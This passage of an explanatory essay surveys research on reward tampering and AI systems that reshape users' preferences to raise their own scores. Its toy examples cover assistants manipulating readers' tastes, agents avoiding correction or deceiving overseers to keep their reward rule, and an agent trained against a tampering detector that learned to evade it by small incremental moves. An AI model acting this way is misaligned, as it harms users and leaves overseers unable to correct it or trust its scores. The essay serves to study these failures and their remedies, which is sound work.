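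Ammann instead looks at the whole process, asking how far the person directs it and whether they can slow it, stop it or change its course. The man at the concerts could have stayed at home on any evening. The woman in the cult may have chosen her first visits freely, but its methods then wore down her ability to leave. Ammann's questions also explain what went wrong with the stimulator. The patient held the dial throughout, but the current gave her a compulsion that made it very hard to stop.

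The idea is less decisive in the girl's case, because her school didn't let her skip lessons. Some good changes also can't be stopped halfway. Ammann offers the idea as a starting point and accepts that some cases will be unclear, such as a person who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender system keeps showing them videos about it.

### Wants that adapt to what is available

Being able to undo a change is a less reliable sign. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined adaptive preferences, which are wants that a person adjusts to what she can get, without choosing to or noticing. The fox of the title can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Strictly, the fox has changed a belief, and it would have an adaptive preference if it lost its taste for sweet grapes. Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with deliberately training oneself to want less.

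He also suggests a way to distinguish adaptation from learning. Suppose a man moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer city life. If his preference reverses when he moves back, he had probably just adapted to where he lived, but if it persists, he may have learned something. By this reasoning, the girl's inability to unlearn her love of quartets counts in favour of her education. But a craving can also outlast its cause, so a lasting change isn't always a sign of learning.

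An AI system could produce an adaptive preference without directly acting on anyone's mind. The briefing assistant could stop offering well-researched reports, and after a year of filler the reader might no longer miss them. Tests for lies, pressure or tricks could easily fail to detect this, because the assistant only took an option away.

People also have adaptive preferences before any AI system influences them. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, how much risk they accept and whether they speak up for themselves. A woman whose family never let her take a job may sincerely not want one. Unlike a thermometer, which leaves the factory calibrated, nobody starts out with preferences free of pressure, so a rule that only prevents new influence would protect the effects of the old. Kanwal and Tran accept that intervention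 may sometimes be needed to preserve people's agency, but an assistant could use the same argument to override any want it found inconvenient. Telling the woman about jobs she could really take and letting her decide would be safer than trying to change her wants directly.

### Openness

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her. They think manipulation probably requires covertness. If she knows about the influence, they call it persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't.

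*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that guilt trips are manipulative without being hidden. When a father reminds his son of everything he has done for him, the son may give in while seeing exactly what is going on. It would be odd to call this coercion, since the son is free to refuse. The drug and the stimulator aren't hidden either. Parfit's imaginary benefactor announces what he is about to do, and the patient with the stimulator turned the dial herself.

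Openness can weaken an influence that depends on concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer them towards a harmful belief without revealing that it had an agenda. After its third reply, about half the participants began to see labels that identified its manipulative tactics and hidden motives. Belief in the harmful claim rose by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the labels and by 3.3 points with them.

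This suggests asking whether an influence would still work if the person knew about it. But the labels also called the chatbot manipulative and described the harm it might do. Such a warning might weaken honest advice too, and the experiment had no honest chatbot to test this. It also measured beliefs rather than preferences. Telling the reader afterwards how she acquired her taste for filler wouldn't remove it, so to protect a preference, the disclosure has to come while she can still refuse the influence.

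### The aim behind the influence

The test closest to the original idea of wireheading is whether anyone is changing the person because she will then be easier to satisfy. Parfit's drug fails this test, since the benefactor creates a desire because he can satisfy it. Carroll and colleagues distinguish a system's incentive to influence someone from its intent to do so. In their account, a system has this intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the influence will serve its objective.

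An incentive to change people is too broad a test on its own. A program that orders mathematics exercises is rewarded for changing what pupils believe, and it would be useless otherwise. Intent is a narrower test, but the stimulator shows that an influence can be disastrous even if nobody intends the result. An assistant that accidentally gives its reader a taste for filler also leads to the same faulty scores as one that planned it. Intent matters more for what happens next, because a system that seeks easily satisfied users will probably try another method when its developer blocks the first.

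### Why later approval is weak evidence

Asking a person whether she is glad of a change may not show whether the influence was legitimate, because the change may have altered the judgement she uses to answer. Checking a damaged thermometer by reading it again has a similar weakness, since it gives the same wrong number. In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant, trained to maximize her future satisfaction, learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, truly satisfied and approving of what the assistant did, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

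They conclude that scoring a system by people's final preferences gives it "carte blanche" to influence them. When the system was scored each day by Bob's preferences on that day, turning him into a conspiracy theorist took three days to produce a net gain in score. If only his final preferences count, the gain comes on the first day, because the objection he had before he was influenced no longer counts.

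We may learn little by asking people whether they approve of how they were influenced, and we learn less the more skilful the tampering is. Suppose, using invented figures, that tampering and legitimate influence are equally common, and that 90% of people approve of legitimate influence afterwards. If tampering is clumsy and only 60% approve of it, approval lowers the probability of tampering from 50% to $0.6/(0.6+0.9)=40\%$, while regret raises it to 80%. If tampering is so skilful that 95% approve, approval raises the probability slightly, to 51%, and regret lowers it to 33%.

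Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern in conversations with Claude. In about 50 cases, users had come to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts that the chatbot supported, and often acted on them. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In about 50 others, users had sent personal messages that the chatbot drafted or coached, and they often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Apparently these users could still judge the messages by their own standards, while the first group's new beliefs had changed how they judged what had happened. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements, but their method could detect one only if the user recognized the harm during the same conversation, so it would miss any change of values that the user was happy with.

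In the chatbot experiment, too, people who saw no labels mostly trusted that the chatbot had good intentions. Their average rating was 5.02 out of 7, compared with 3.51 among those who saw the labels.

Later approval should still count for something, though. The girl never consented to her music lessons, and by her earlier tastes they were a waste of time. If her later judgement counts for nothing, it is hard to explain why the lessons were good for her, and the same is true of any education that changes what people enjoy. Asking other music lovers instead would raise the same problem, because their education shaped their judgement too.

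A better response is to ask how much of her judgement the influence left unchanged. An engineer checks a suspect thermometer against one that nobody has tampered with. The girl can't set aside her new taste, but she remembers the old songs, knows people who never took to quartets, and has views about friendship, money and time that the lessons hardly affected. She can use these to decide whether the lessons were worth it. Her approval counts for more than the approval of someone whose education changed all their standards at once and kept them away from anyone who disagreed.

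The same approach helps with the patient. She demanded the stimulator back while under a compulsion it had caused, so her demand is poor evidence that it served her well. Her pleas to limit her access went against the compulsion, which suggests they came from a part of her judgement that the stimulation had not affected.

### What a developer could measure

Developers can collect much of the evidence without first settling the moral questions. They can quiz users on facts, record what users agreed to, survey them months later, and withdraw an assistant for a while to see whether a new taste fades. They can also test for something like intent by changing how the system's actions affect people and checking whether it adjusts its behaviour to keep its influence. But Carroll and colleagues report no consensus on how to define or measure intent, and some proposed definitions require access to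 a model of the world that a language model doesn't hold in any readable form.

Even recognizing manipulation in a text is hard. When two researchers on Smith and colleagues' team separately labelled 100 chatbot replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between their labels and a language model's was only 0.01 to 0.11. The team therefore took the experiment's labels from the chatbot's own plans, which an outsider wouldn't have for a real product.

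Other measurements depend on a moral judgement from the start. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on how far a system may move people's preferences:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_0$ is another policy to compare it with, $d$ measures the distance between the preferences expected under each policy, and $B$ is the most influence allowed in total.

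Suppose the reader's score for filler rises by one point a day from 2 to 9, and would have stayed at 2 under the comparison policy. Over ten days, the distances between the two scores are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, then 7 on each of the last two days, for a total of 42. If she comes to love poetry instead, at the same rate, the total is also 42, because the formula measures the size of a change and not its legitimacy.

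A different comparison could separate poetry from filler. If $\pi_0$ is a good human teacher, who would also have taught the reader to love poetry but not filler, the total for poetry drops towards zero and the total for filler stays at 42. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible comparison for education. But before choosing the teacher, the developer must decide that such teaching is an acceptable way to change someone's tastes.

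Records of how people's answers change don't show why they changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines moral judgements that shift over time, suggests that developers could give more weight to recent answers if people have formed better preferences, but should use methods that resist noise if the answers only fluctuate. Developers need to know what caused the shift before they can choose between these approaches.

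### Preferences about preferences

One way to judge a change to someone's preferences is by that person's own preferences about what to want, sometimes called meta-preferences. The gambler wants to bet but also wants to stop wanting to, and the patient craved the current but asked for someone to keep it from her. The therapy gives the gambler the wants he would like to have, while Parfit's drug gives its victim a want he would rather not have. Parfit answers the view that counts satisfied desires by asking whether the person would prefer a whole life with the addiction or one without it.

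Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users directly about their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. A social media company could ask how much time people would like to spend on its site next month, have its recommender system respect the answers, and later ask whether they approve of any change. But the company could lose money if people want to spend less time there. There may also be meta-preferences that no system should respect, such as a wish to become crueller.

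A reward function that scores only events in the world can't express these preferences directly. Suppose the briefing assistant spends a day trying to give readers a taste for filler, succeeds with half of them, and then sends everyone filler for nine days. By a reader's original taste, the ten days are worth 18 whether or not the attempt worked, because the assistant did the same things and she received the same briefings. But a reader who doesn't want to start loving filler cares a great deal whether it worked. No choice of numbers for $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ can express this, because the reader's new state of mind isn't one of the function's inputs. Penalizing the attempt wouldn't help, because the penalty would be the same whether or not a reader's taste changed.

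The designer can instead score the whole history. In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model, an objective $U(\xi)$ can depend on a record $\xi$ of everything that happens, including the person's state of mind at every step. It can therefore rank a history in which the reader keeps her taste above one in which she loses it, even if the briefings are identical. It can also make an exception for changes she requested, if the record includes her request.

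Kanwal and Tran have the system look for the best policy within limits set by meta-preferences. Unlike a penalty, a limit can't be outweighed by a large enough reward. However, one of their proposed limits is that the person mustn't be too dissatisfied with the whole history when she judges it by her final preferences. A reader who has come to love filler would be satisfied, so this limit would allow the policy that changed her. Kanwal and Tran pair it with a limit on total influence, which would rule out that policy if it were strict enough.

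Meta-preferences can change too. An assistant that must respect the reader's wish to keep her old taste could first persuade her to give up that wish, then change the taste with her permission. Limits on the assistant would therefore have to protect both the wish and the taste, while still allowing her to change her mind about either.

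## Remedies that change which preferences score the agent

A designer who can't reliably separate legitimate influence from tampering might prefer an agent that gains nothing from either. Everitt and colleagues describe several such designs for machines. They expect locks and encryption to fail eventually, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. Their designs leave the reward channel within the agent's reach but change the agent's objective so that interfering with the channel no longer benefits it. Each design makes assumptions about the scorer that a person often doesn't meet.

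### Scoring by the present rule

For an ordinary agent, the rule installed on each future day scores that day, so a plan is worth the sum of $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent able to rewrite its own code should score the whole plan by the rule it has now. At time $k$ it maximizes

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k),$$

where $m$ is the last step. This is the fix that Demski gives for the easy problem of wireheading, and it removes the gain from flipping the settings in the diamond grid.

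But the agent's objective changes whenever the rule does. The agent might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. A change-aware agent plans for such changes. In the second version of the grid, it predicts that it would stop gathering rocks once the user had corrected its rule, which is a loss by its present rule. It therefore avoids both the user and the settings, so its rule is neither corrected nor tampered with, and it goes on gathering rocks.

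A change-ignoring agent chooses each action as if its current rule would govern all its later actions. It doesn't see a correction as a loss, so it has no reason to walk around the user. It meets her, receives the right rule and gathers diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the rule from accidents or to let the user change it. They also cite work suggesting that Q-learning, a common training algorithm, may produce change-ignoring agents without special effort.

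Suppose the assistant scores its plans by the preferences that the reader of the briefings has on the day it makes the plan. On day one she would give a report 6 and filler or a poem 2. Changing her taste to filler and then supplying it would be worth 18, while ten reports would be worth 60, so the assistant leaves her taste alone. But the totals are the same for the poetry course, so the assistant refuses that too. It would refuse even if she had asked for the course, unless its scoring rule gave enough credit for granting her request.

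The two designs behave differently when someone else is about to change her preferences. Suppose a friend will get her interested in poetry, so that from day six she gives poems a 9, and the assistant could spend day one talking her out of it. A change-aware assistant foresees that if it doesn't interfere, it will send poems for the last five days. By today's scores of 6 for a report and 2 for a poem, its ten days would be worth $5\times6+5\times2=40$. Talking her out of poetry uses up the first day but secures nine days of reports, worth 54, so it interferes. A change-ignoring assistant assumes it will keep sending reports whatever happens, so it compares 60 for leaving her alone with 54 for interfering. It leaves her alone, and on day six it starts sending poems.

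Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for results like the change-aware assistant's, in which the system keeps a person at preferences she would otherwise have left behind. They expect the same problem from a system that learns a person's preferences once and serves them indefinitely. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial approval might encourage unhealthy thought patterns that he was about to question. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because if the chatbot has kept him from changing, he will probably give the same answers as before.

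Lock-in can also work through people's beliefs. The diagrams of Everitt and colleagues treat the intended reward as fixed, but we can let it change by adding arrows from the agent's action to the user's beliefs and from those beliefs to the next rule. For a change-aware agent, this creates a path from its action to the score, through the user's beliefs, the next rule and the agent's next action. The agent may then have an incentive to deceive the user so that she doesn't correct the rule. For example, an AI system running a company purely for profit could hide the company's emissions from shareholders who would otherwise tell it to pollute less.

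According to the diagram, among agents that score by the present rule, only the change-aware agent will try to preserve the beliefs behind that rule. For the change-ignoring agent, no path runs from the user's beliefs to the score, so it has no incentive to preserve or change them. However, it mispredicts its own behaviour and may begin projects that it will abandon or undo once the rule changes. It will also send the reader filler from then on if she acquires a taste for it, whether by accident or because another company's assistant tampered with her.

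### Learning a fact that the agent can't change

Another remedy is to have the agent treat the correct settings, $\Theta_*$, as an unknown fact about the world, and treat whatever the user says or does as evidence about them. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning already does this. In the second grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and gathers them. If the designer adds a source of corrections that the agent knows is untrustworthy, the agent disregards it. Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the agent's only possible incentive to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. This incentive is usually welcome, but it could lead the agent to interrogate the user by force.

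Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, state the general condition behind this remedy. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can reveal which reward function is right but can't help to make it right. In symbols,

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h),$$

where $h$ is everything the agent has done and seen, and $\mu$ ranges over the ways the world might be. The world alone determines how likely each reward function $R$ is to be the right one, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about the world.

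In one example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is. If the parents agree and the child doesn't know what they think, asking either one reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask, and asking the mother leads to the higher reward. A learning process is riggable when the agent can shift the average result in this way.

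A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a sure loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because doing so yields $10-1=9$ points, while asking the father yields 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that an optimal agent takes a sure loss of this kind.

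Preventing the agent from changing the average reward function is not enough. In another of their chess examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white and gets a point if white wins, or plays black and gets a point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Whether or not it swaps, each reward function is equally likely, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will swap, because it then gets its point for losing, which is far easier than winning.

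In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) let a learning agent take only actions for which two predictions of its reward agree. One prediction comes from the agent's model of how the world behaves, including its own sensors, and the other from its beliefs about what the human values. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the reader gives filler a 2 or a 9. If it sends her filler without changing her taste, both predictions give an even chance of a 9, so the rule allows it. If it first changes her taste, its model of the world predicts a 9 with certainty while its beliefs about her values still give even odds, so the rule forbids the plan.

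Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent limited in this way tries to improve only the state of the world, as it currently understands the human's values, and not the evidence. They point out that deciding to look in a fridge shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk inside, though seeing the milk should. Their scheme covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumes that at least one action is always allowed. If a friend is going to change the reader's taste whatever the assistant does, the two predictions could disagree for every action, and the assistant would have no allowed action.

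When a reader's tastes can change, the main question is which fact the assistant is supposed to learn. If that fact is what she wants on the day she reads each briefing, the assistant's actions can change it, and the diagram gets a direct path from action through $\Theta_*$ to reward. The assistant can correctly predict that she will love filler after the detour, and collect its 81 points without falsifying any evidence. Learning a latent reward was a good protection when the task was fixed, but here it doesn't stop the assistant from changing the preferences it is learning.

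If the assistant is scored by what the user wanted on day one, it can't change the preferences that determine its score, but it has to keep serving them permanently, even if her tastes change.

### What she would have wanted anyway

Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function written in the envelope an hour ago can't influence that function. An agent told to maximize whatever function the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. If the instruction is to maximize the function the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again can't influence it. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

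The envelopes correspond closely to three ways of scoring the briefing assistant: by the reader's starting tastes, by her final tastes, or by the tastes she would have had without it. The third way does not hold her to her starting tastes, because people change without help from AI systems. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the designer chooses a safe policy that should influence the user as little as possible. The agent predicts which rule would have resulted from that policy and scores its real actions by that rule. In the second grid, an agent following the safe policy would go to the user and stay there. The actual agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the rule, so it gathers diamonds.

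Suppose that if the assistant left the reader alone, she would tire of long reports and, from day six, give reports a 3 and filler a 5.

| Plan for ten days | By her starting scores | By the scores she would have given if left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ten reports | 60 | 45 |
| Five reports, then five days of filler | 40 | 55 |
| A day spent changing her taste, then nine days of filler | 18 | 33 |

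If the agent is judged by the scores she would have given without its influence, its best plan is to follow her tastes as they drift, which earns $5\times6+5\times5=55$. Changing her tastes earns 33, because her new enthusiasm for filler doesn't count. This agent doesn't try to preserve her old tastes or push her towards new ones.

It is less clear whether following the drift serves her well. She might be tired of reports because she has learned what she needed from them, or because she is sleeping badly. Carroll and colleagues object that a person's natural changes aren't guaranteed to be good, and that scoring the agent this way means giving up on helping her improve on them. The assistant also gets no credit for anything she comes to value because of its work. If one of its reports gets her interested in astronomy and she asks for more, her request may not count toward its score, because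 she wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues note that an agent may ignore a genuine correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

The choice of a safe policy also determines which preferences count as correct. Armstrong and colleagues tested a counterfactual agent in a small grid based on the child's dilemma, with money in one direction and a stethoscope in the other. The agent could visit either parent first, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. The safe policy was to go straight to the mother, so the correct career was by definition whatever she would say. They trained each agent 1,000 times by Q-learning and compared it with a standard agent, which treated the first answer it got as final.

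When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoided asking. Without an answer, it counted each career as half right, so it took the money, which it valued at $\tfrac12\times10-0.1=4.9$. By the mother's standard, it earned −0.1. The counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the standard agent made an unnecessary trip to hear the mother's answer before taking the money, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9.

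When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent, the standard agent asked the father because he was nearer. It valued this plan at 5.2, but by the mother's standard the plan was worth only 2.45, while the counterfactual agent's plan was worth 5.0. These results are good evidence that an agent with a manipulable learning process will avoid asking questions or will ask whoever is more convenient. The experimenters made the mother's answer the standard by choosing a safe policy that asked her. Choosing one that asked the father would have made his answer the standard, so the results don't show that the mother was right.

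A designer has to make the same kind of decision for the reader, with less information. The safe policy might be no briefing, a newspaper, or an assistant that only asks what she wants to read, and each could leave her with different tastes. Even the assistant's questions might influence her. Armstrong and colleagues accept that an uninfluenceable process requires the designer to work out a great deal rigorously in advance. They add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

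### People act on their preferences

Scoring the agent by starting, present or counterfactual preferences changes how it values events but not what it expects to happen. These remedies therefore need a further assumption, which Everitt and colleagues call privacy, meaning that the reward rule affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A rule stored in a computer often comes close to this. Everitt and colleagues give an exception in which other people can inspect the rule, and the agent changes it to convince them that it will cooperate.

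Privacy fails badly for people because they act on their preferences all day. The reader's preferences affect where she goes, whom she sees and whether she opens the briefing.

Suppose she spends so much time with her friends that she reads on only six of the ten days, and an unread briefing scores 0. At her starting score of 6 for each report she reads, ten reports are worth 36. The assistant could instead spend day one making her lose interest in her friends. She would then read on the other nine days, and nine reports would be worth 54. The assistant gains 18 points by changing what she wants, even though it uses the scores she gave before it did anything and doesn't change her opinion of reports or filler.

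Scoring by what she would have wanted doesn't help either, if she would have gone on giving reports a 6. A change-ignoring assistant has the same incentive as long as it predicts her behaviour correctly. In the diagram, the path now runs from the action to her interest in her friends, then to the number of days she reads, and then to the reward. It no longer passes through the rule that scores the briefings.

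A broader score for the assistant could fix this example. She surely cared about her friends on day one, and if the designer had included the time she spends with them, the plan could have lost more than it gained. But this fix requires the designer to include everything of value that a change in her preferences might affect.

A fuller score may also have to include things that the remedy excludes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a man who drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. An AI system that serves his original aim does best by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and therefore drinks two. This raises his score from −1 to a perfect 0 by his original preferences, but his new situation scores −5 by the preferences he ends up with, which include the burden of worrying. To prevent this, the designer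 would have to score his anxiety directly. But his anxiety is part of the new scoring rule, and Everitt and colleagues also assume that a rule scores only the state of the world, not the rule that replaces it.

The failure of privacy also gives agents a reason to obstruct people. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot that helps a player in a cooking game, where doing a job makes the player like it more. At first she cares only about the team's score and about delivering finished soups. One day she wanders into a corner of the kitchen and decides to carry an onion back to a pot, which takes little effort and would help the team. If she does, she will become interested in onions and spend more time on them, which has no value under her starting preferences. A robot scored by those preferences therefore tries to block her way, because her tastes affect what she does next.

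### The would-be poet

Scoring by starting preferences can also lead an agent to destroy those preferences. For example, Parfit's would-be poet, whom Carroll and colleagues call Derek, longs for a life he will come to hate. An assistant that scores its plan by Derek's starting preferences should motivate him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though each day from then on is worth −10 by the preferences he has acquired.

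An assistant gave the reader a taste for filler because that made points easier to earn. Derek's assistant gains nothing by changing what he wants, and would score just as well if he loved being a poet. His preferences change because he gets what he asked for. This is why an agent that ignores a person's later preferences can still change them, and why Carroll and colleagues conclude that the later self's dissatisfaction could be arbitrarily large.

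Scoring by what Derek would have wanted anyway gives the same advice. If the assistant left him alone, he would keep his ambition and never act on it, so his counterfactual preferences are the same as his starting ones. An assistant that scores each day by his preferences on that day would leave him alone, but that method turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Perhaps the assistant should encourage Derek. He wanted to pursue poetry even though he knew it might not make him happy, and people do sacrifice contentment for a vocation. Carroll and colleagues label the encouragement undesirable but acknowledge that readers may disagree. A designer who picks a scoring rule for general use has to decide such cases before knowing which users are like Derek.

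### Cutting the path through the person

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, also change what the agent assumes will happen when it scores a plan. The designer marks part of the world as delicate, and the agent scores each plan as if its actions had no effect on that part.

In one toy example, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10. A person may be standing on the short path, and the agent could push him aside. The objective treats the person's condition as delicate, so if the agent pushes him, it gets the reward it would have received with him still in the way, which is 0. It gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

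This remedy handles the case of the reader's friends better than the others do. If her interest in her friends is delicate, the assistant has to calculate as if she kept it and read on only six days. Nine reports can't be worth more than 36 in that calculation, so the assistant gains nothing by spending a day turning her against her friends. The remedy doesn't improve the result for Derek, because an assistant that calculates as if he will keep his ambition will still encourage him to become a poet.

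The method removes a reason to avoid influencing people as well as a reason to influence them. Suppose the reports are so long that the reader gradually stops seeing her friends. The assistant's objective treats her interest in them as unchanged, so it doesn't count the loss. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. Its reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but its random actions may still change them.

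Farquhar and colleagues therefore need the delicate part to be stable, meaning unlikely to change much unless somebody is trying to change it. A locked safe is stable in this sense because random fiddling rarely opens it, but a person's tastes may not be. According to Carroll and colleagues, the simulated recommender system in Farquhar's own paper shows that many real settings lack this stability.

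The designer must also decide which parts of the user's mind count as delicate. It may be acceptable to reward a recommender system for earning a user's loyalty but not for changing her preferences. But a news report on a corrupt official changes what the reader knows, how much she trusts the government and what she wants to read the next day, and it is hard to say which of these effects the system's reward should exclude. If the designer treats everything in the user's mind as delicate, a teaching program gets no reward for what its students learn.

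### Rewards based on the agent's own beliefs

Hibbard's remedy deals with false inputs by computing the reward from what the agent believes about the world rather than from what the camera shows. In the third version of the grid, an agent that has watched itself fill its view with fake diamonds still believes that the real ones are where they were, so its reward doesn't rise. Everitt and Hutter compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people pleasant illusions while they stay inside. An agent that maximizes its reward signal would enter the machine, but one that values states of the world would not.

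The rule has to be able to read the agent's beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% sure the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent's model switched formats and the rule stayed the same, the rule would reward the opposite behaviour. The agent's observations must also sometimes show whether it is making progress, since an agent that never sees the goal area can't form accurate beliefs about it. And the designer has to specify which states of the world are good, which Everitt and Hutter regard as the main drawback when the goal is something as vague as making people happy.

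When a person scores the assistant, this remedy helps wherever the assistant knows something that the score conceals, such as that it altered the log or lied about experts. It doesn't help if the assistant gives that person a taste for filler, because she then really does like filler, and the assistant's accurate beliefs about her no longer protect the reward.

### When every possible self must agree

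The remaining proposal takes no person's earlier or later self as the authority. Carroll and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become likes its result at least as much as the result of the system doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta.$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total by the preferences of self $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system should choose one that can't be replaced by another passing policy that is better for one self without being worse for another. The system may influence people only if every self they might become agrees.

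Unlike the other remedies, this one was designed for people, and it works poorly on the machine. In the second grid, the agent can flip the settings for rocks and diamonds separately, so one reachable rule penalizes rocks and another penalizes diamonds. Any change to the contents of the goal area therefore scores worse under at least one reachable rule, and the agent can do nothing useful. The proposal counts every reachable set of preferences, however it came about. This seems absurd for the grid, where nobody thinks that a rule produced by stepping on a square should count.

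For both Derek and Bob, the only plan that passes is to leave him alone. The reader's case depends on what would happen if the assistant did nothing. Suppose a human editor would otherwise send her the same reports, worth 60 both by her present taste and by the taste for filler she might acquire. No plan beats 60 by her present taste, and only sending ten reports matches it, so the assistant must send the reports and can't offer the poetry course.

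If she would otherwise get nothing, inaction is worth 0 to both selves and almost any plan passes. The detour is worth 18 and 81, but ten days of filler with no attempt to change her taste are worth 20 and 90, so the assistant wouldn't spend a day changing her. It could still send her filler from the start, because that plan is acceptable to both selves and no other plan is better for one without being worse for the other. The reader dislikes filler and may never come to like it, but the opinion of a self who doesn't exist yet helps to justify sending it.

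The condition also allows the system to make the thirsty man anxious. Once anxious, he worries whether he drinks one unit or two, and he would rather drink two. Every self he could become therefore prefers the result to inaction, even though the system made him anxious to get it. Carroll and colleagues list this case as hard to assess.

They regard excessive caution as the main drawback of their proposal, since doing nothing may be the only policy it permits in many settings. They suggest that developers in that position should ask whether to build the system at all.

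## Remedies that change how feedback is collected

An engineer worried about a thermometer usually starts by protecting it with a case, a lock or a sealed cable. The designer can likewise protect the log in the ten-day example by keeping it on a computer that the assistant can't reach and storing a second copy of every score. A capable enough agent might still get in, but the designer can add stronger protection because the assistant doesn't need the log to write a briefing.

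The assistant needs the reader, and she can't score a briefing she hasn't read. Anything she reads may change what she believes or likes, so cutting every route from the assistant to her mind would also stop it from doing its job. Kumar and colleagues expect feedback that an agent can influence to become normal in important applications, especially where people provide it.

The designer could still limit the assistant's contact with people, for instance to one page of plain text a day. That would rule out some quick tricks, but a page of text is enough for the assistant to make someone like filler.

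### An alarm in place of a lock

A designer who can't isolate the judge could watch for tampering and penalize it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried this in the simulator where an agent collects apples and reads its reward from the distance between two blocks. They trained a neural network on labelled examples to recognize tampering. The network caught every episode that contained tampering when tested on an agent it had not seen before.

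They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector's estimate, and ended the episode whenever the estimated probability of tampering passed 50%. The agent still tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% for an agent trained without the detector (a difference well within the variation between runs). In 46% of episodes it tampered undetected. It had learned to go back and forth between the blocks and move each one a little at a time.

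An assistant that changed a reader's taste a little every morning could escape notice in much the same way. Uesato and colleagues suggest also using a detector to decide whether to release a system. The agent then gets no training in evading the detector, unless the developer keeps retraining until some version passes.

### Checking one source against another

Everitt and colleagues gave the problem a general form in 2017. Each situation $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, but the agent observes

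$$\hat R(s)=C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ can distort the reward differently in each situation. For the household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower, $C_s$ turns any true reward into 1 there and leaves rewards elsewhere alone.

They measure an agent's loss by how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the facts from the start. Their first result is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can bring its worst-case loss below half of the worst loss any agent could suffer. This is because observed rewards then carry no information about true ones. Any remedy must therefore assume something about how corruption works, and a remedy for human judges must assume something about how people can change.

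Another problem is that an ordinary agent learns the reward of a situation only while it is in that situation. The robot can learn the reward of standing in the shower only from a sensor that the shower has broken. Decoupled feedback lets an agent learn about a situation while it is in a different one. For example, the robot could go to the kitchen and ask somebody there whether standing in the shower is useful.

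In a small example of how this can help, a robot moves between two rooms and knows that at most one of them corrupts the feedback it receives there. In each room, the feedback is that the first room is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. This must be true, because it could be false only if both rooms corrupted the feedback. An ordinary agent would receive feedback only about the room it was in. It would get a 0 in the first room and a 1 in the second, and couldn't rule out that both rooms are really worth 0, or that both are worth 1.

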